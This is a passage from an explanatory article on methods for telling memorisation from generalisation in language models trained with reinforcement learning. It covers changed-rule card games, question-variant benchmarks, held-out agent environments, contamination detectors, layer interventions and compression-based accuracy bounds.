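Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 201 scores about 0.50, because it loses all of the first half of the score and almost none of the second.

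Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until its average reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. Random rewards had raised the same model's score on MATH500, an old public test, so the lack of a reliable gain on fresh problems suggests memorisation.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* concludes that random rewards seem to help Qwen mainly because of contamination, not strong mathematical ability. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because it changed more than the age of the problems. The new task was pure arithmetic, and the reward was graded instead of all-or-nothing. The paper's explanation also relies on clipping, which can favour tokens the model is already confident of, but not tokens with a probability of 0.5, a typical value in the 10-step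 problems. High confidence can come from familiarity with a type of problem as well as from memory. A cleaner comparison would use new problems that match MATH500 in subject, style and difficulty.

### Changed rules

Changing one rule of the task also makes a stored answer useless. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) did this with a card game in which the model must use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new values.

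Suppose the cards are a queen, 8, 4 and 2. Under the training rule, the queen counts as 10, and 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 24. Under the new rule, it counts as 12, so adding the cards gives 26, but (12 − 8) × (4 + 2) = 24. A model that still writes 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 is still applying the old rule.

The experiment compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Both started from the same Llama model after some initial SFT and used equal amounts of computation. A second task was to follow directions through city streets:

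| Change in the test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards: new values for jack, queen and king | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Streets: "left" and "right" instead of compass directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Pictures of cards: red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Pictures of streets: other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

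The second row counts correct steps, not completed routes. Reinforcement learning improved performance in every row and SFT reduced it, which is the basis for the paper's title. But in the card game, the reinforcement-learning model still failed on 85% of hands under the new rule, even with several attempts at each hand and messages from a checking program in between. The gain under the new rule was 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking and only 0.5 with one, so part of what transferred may have been skill at correcting mistakes.

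Reinforcement learning did not work without the initial SFT, because the model wrote rambling answers that earned no useful reward. It also could not restore performance under the new rule after too much SFT.

To find out what the SFT models had learned, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, built a "fake" version of the test, in which the prompt gives the new rule but the program scores answers by the old one. A Llama model trained on answers alone solved 71% of hands under the usual rule and none when the face cards counted as 5. In the fake version it solved 68%. The model could still play the game, but it ignored the sentence that gave the cards' values. That sentence had never changed in training, so ignoring it had never led to a wrong answer, just as running past the coin's usual place lost the agent no reward in CoinRun.

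If the sentence had varied, the model would have had a reason to read it. Lin and colleagues trained other models on prompts with many different card values, on worked solutions, or on both:

| Training of the Llama model | Usual rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards | Fake version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 68% |
| SFT, answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
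| SFT, worked solutions | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% | 0% |
| SFT, worked solutions, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% | 0% |

The second row shows why a low score under a changed rule is not enough to diagnose memorisation. This model followed the new rule when the values were small but failed when they were above 10, so the larger numbers seem to have caused the failures. The fake version separates the two causes, because a model that merely finds the new numbers hard gets no credit under the old rule.

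These results undermine the idea that SFT must memorise, but they don't show that SFT alone does as well as reinforcement learning. The worked solutions came from another model that had learned each task by reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also used average test scores to choose which saved version of each model to report. And the explanation fits some models better than others. A Qwen model trained on answers alone solved 23% of hands when face cards were worth 5, but only 1% in the fake version.

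### Close variants of a question

For a single problem, changing a number is the equivalent of changing a rule. The model trained on the sail problem learned to answer 12.8 when the pressure was 32 pounds. If the pressure is 64 pounds, the right answer is 16, and a model that still answers 12.8 has memorised the problem. The experimenter can also compare the model's score on a set of variants with its score on the originals. A much lower score on the variants suggests memorisation, provided that the variants are no harder.

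Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 current models on 136 families of four closely related questions. The questions are easy for people and involve tasks such as counting mugs in a photograph or following a rule for rearranging letters. Each family has one original and three variants with different names, wording or layout. Every model answered each question six times. The strictest score is the probability that four answers to each of the four questions, drawn at random from those six, are all correct:

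family score = product over the four questions of C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where c is the number of correct answers to a question and C(6, 4) = 15 is the number of ways to pick four answers from six. A model with a single wrong answer among its 24 has a success rate of 96%, but its family score is 5/15, or 33%. Some of the averages were:

| Model | One answer to one question | Four answers to all four questions |
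|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Most of the drop from the first column to the second is not due to memorisation. About half the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. Refusals alone lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. An automated judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to errors in reading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

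A model that had memorised the original questions would score higher on them than on their variants. The 12 best models' scores on the two differed by at most 4.5 points, and the original was the hardest question in about a quarter of the families with failures, as expected by chance. But the originals were new too, so no model could have memorised them. Measuring memorisation this way would require originals that had already been published.

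The clearest sign of memorisation appeared in only 8% of wrong answers, where the model responded to a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that had changed, for example by giving the textbook answer to an altered riddle. Kelly and colleagues also found families of questions in which most models failed on the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. An unusually hard variant would explain that pattern better than memorisation by each model.

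The failure rates apply to these questions, not to easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five older models got it wrong in four tries, and selected variants in a similar way.

### Environments left out of training

A language model trained to act over many turns can be tested on a whole environment that it has not trained in. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five: a shopping website (WebShop), questions answered with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a text version of Minecraft (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one at a time and tested it in all five. Scores are out of 100:

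| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the other environments. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the average gains were 50.7 and 3.3 points.

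Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard WebShop tasks from 17.4 to 77.5, which is evidence against explaining this large gap by memorisation of the training tasks. The agents had learned things that apply across the website, such as its commands and page layout, but are of little use in a household simulator. The unseen environments also require different knowledge and differ in how forgiving they are. For example, ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens.", so an agent gets no hint about what went wrong.

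Training in one environment sometimes lowered scores in another. After training on BabyAI, the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues explain that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, so the agent came to depend on a list that WebShop doesn't provide. If so, the list acted as a cue, but the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so the explanation can't be complete. An experimenter could test this explanation by removing the list from BabyAI and repeating the training.

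Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, probably because shopping also involves searching, but lowered its ALFWorld score by almost 10. An average over unseen environments can hide both effects. Training in all five environments, in turn or mixed together, gave strong results in each but left none of them for a held-out test.

When new environments are scarce, a program can combine existing ones. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, started with 300 small programs that each pose a problem and check the answer. Two programs can be chained if the first produces the type of data the second accepts. Suppose one sorts a list, the next finds the largest gap between neighbouring numbers, and a third counts the divisors of its input. The list 9, 2, 15 becomes 2, 9, 15, then 7, then 2. In one type of problem, the model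 must give all three results, and its reward is the share it gets right before its first mistake. In another, it sees the original input and the final result and must work out the order of the steps.

They trained two models with 14 billion parameters and tested them on six benchmarks of programming, mathematics, puzzles, following instructions and reading long texts:

| Model | Before | Trained on single environments | Trained on combinations |
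|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |

Training on combinations of 50 environments worked about as well as training on 300 separate ones. Both used the same number of problems, but a combined problem can contain up to 12 smaller ones, so the models trained on combinations also had more practice. The environments were built without using the benchmarks, which rules out one route for memorisation. The models may still have seen benchmark problems in pretraining, since one of the six benchmarks was AIME 2024.

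### Answers that converge

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can leave traces of the training problems in a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps and looked for three-word sequences that recurred in at least half of its answers to the same problem. The number of recurring sequences that were steps of algebra or logic rose from 856 to 4,673 for training problems and from 840 to 3,476 for problems the model had not trained on. Its answers became more alike for both groups, but more so for the training problems.

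Their detector turns this into a score. The experimenter samples several answers to one problem and measures the edit distance between each pair, which is the number of characters or other units that must change to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer. The score is

score = average of the k smallest nearest-neighbour distances

Suppose five answers have nearest-neighbour distances of 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60. With k = 3, the score is 0.13. A low score suggests that the problem was in the RLVR training set. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on models that outsiders can't inspect.

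Given a randomly chosen training problem and a randomly chosen other problem, the detector scores the training problem lower about 70% of the time, averaged over eight models, with a range of 57% to 80% across models. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the best earlier method averaged 60%. The scores are useful evidence about a large set of problems but weak evidence about any one of them.

A model will also give similar answers to an easy problem with one standard solution, whether or not it trained on that problem. For four of the eight models, the unseen problems came from different collections than the training problems, including hard contests, so difficulty may account for some of the separation between seen and unseen problems. Forty of those 300 "unseen" problems were from MATH500, which was probably in the Qwen models' pretraining data. The detector tests for exposure during RLVR and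 can miss earlier exposure.

A negative result doesn't prove that a model never trained on the tested problems. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that many detection scores fell after reinforcement learning on clean problems. A positive result doesn't prove memorisation either, because training on a problem can teach a model a method that works on others.

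### Recall inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training it with uninformative or wrong rewards. One sign of memorisation was that, on MATH500, the model gave higher probability to the right answers after training but lower probability to the full text. In Llama and OLMo models, both probabilities fell.

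They then treated problems that the model failed before RLVR but solved afterwards as leaked, and compared them with problems whose results had not changed. They swapped activity between the networks from before and after training, and the results suggested that recall begins in layers 18 to 20. To test this, they restored part of those layers to its state before RLVR. Accuracy on the leaked problems fell from 98% to 86% in MATH500 and from 88% to 72% in MinervaMath, but stayed at 70% in LiveMathBench.

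A more selective version, which can be used as an audit, applies a simple classifier to layer 19 to flag prompts that look leaked, then halves the activity of 50 units for those prompts only. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 MATH500 problems that the model had newly learned to solve, and with the intervention the model no longer solved 19 of the 128. It flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and none of the 100 from LiveMathBench. If a correct answer is lost when the units' activity is halved, it probably depended on those units.

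It is less certain that those units hold memorised answers, because the evidence depends on how Yan and colleagues identified leaked problems. Training can turn a wrong answer into a right one for reasons other than memorisation, such as better formatting. The original model also scored 78% on the leaked MATH500 problems, although it was supposed to have got them wrong. In the partial-prompt test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the 272 MinervaMath problems when given 60% of the text, so there is little independent evidence that it had memorised those problems. The units might instead support methods for familiar kinds of problem. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller Qwen model but do not claim that it holds for other model families.

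### Guarantees from the size of the update

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves a lower limit on a model's accuracy on new problems, whereas the checks so far look for evidence of memorisation. If a short file can describe how RLVR changed the model, that file is too small to store hundreds of thousands of unrelated answers, so a high training score must come mostly from something the problems share.

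For a reward of 0 or 1, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − (1 + 1/√n) · √[(C · ln 2 + 2 · ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)]

Here C is the size in bits of the compressed change to the model, m is the number of training problems, and n is the number of answers sampled per problem. The guarantee is stronger when C is smaller or m is larger.

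Ordinary RLVR changes far too many parameters to give a useful accuracy guarantee. Zhu and colleagues used it to train a teacher model, then trained a student to imitate the teacher while adjusting only a handful of parameters, each rounded to one of five values. They did this with Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using about 439,000 to 2.5 million problems. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. At 95% confidence, the student's guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below its measured accuracy and 9–51% above the base model's. The guarantee does not cover the teacher.

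The guarantee becomes useless for small training sets. Suppose the change takes up 5,000 bits and n is 64. With the 456,285 mathematics problems, the theorem subtracts about 7 points from the training accuracy. With the 1,209 problems in the earlier comparison with one-problem training, it subtracts 135 points, so the guaranteed accuracy is below zero. To subtract only 10 points, the whole change would have to fit into about 14 bits. A failed guarantee is therefore no sign of memorisation, because it may only mean that the training set is small or the change compresses badly.

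Even a successful guarantee applies only to new problems drawn in the same way as the training problems, so a model that relies on a cue common to all of them can pass. The proof also assumes that the base model was fixed before the training problems were drawn. Many of these problems came from public collections. If the base model had already seen them, its training score could include recalled answers that the size of the later change does not reveal.

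Zhu and colleagues also give a version for a separate set of labelled problems that were not used to choose the model. This version's formula does not include the size of the change. With 1,000 such problems and one answer to each, the lower limit at 95% confidence is 3.9 points below the measured score (√(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.039). This guarantee is tighter than the one from 456,285 training problems, and it holds for a model trained on any number of problems, including one.
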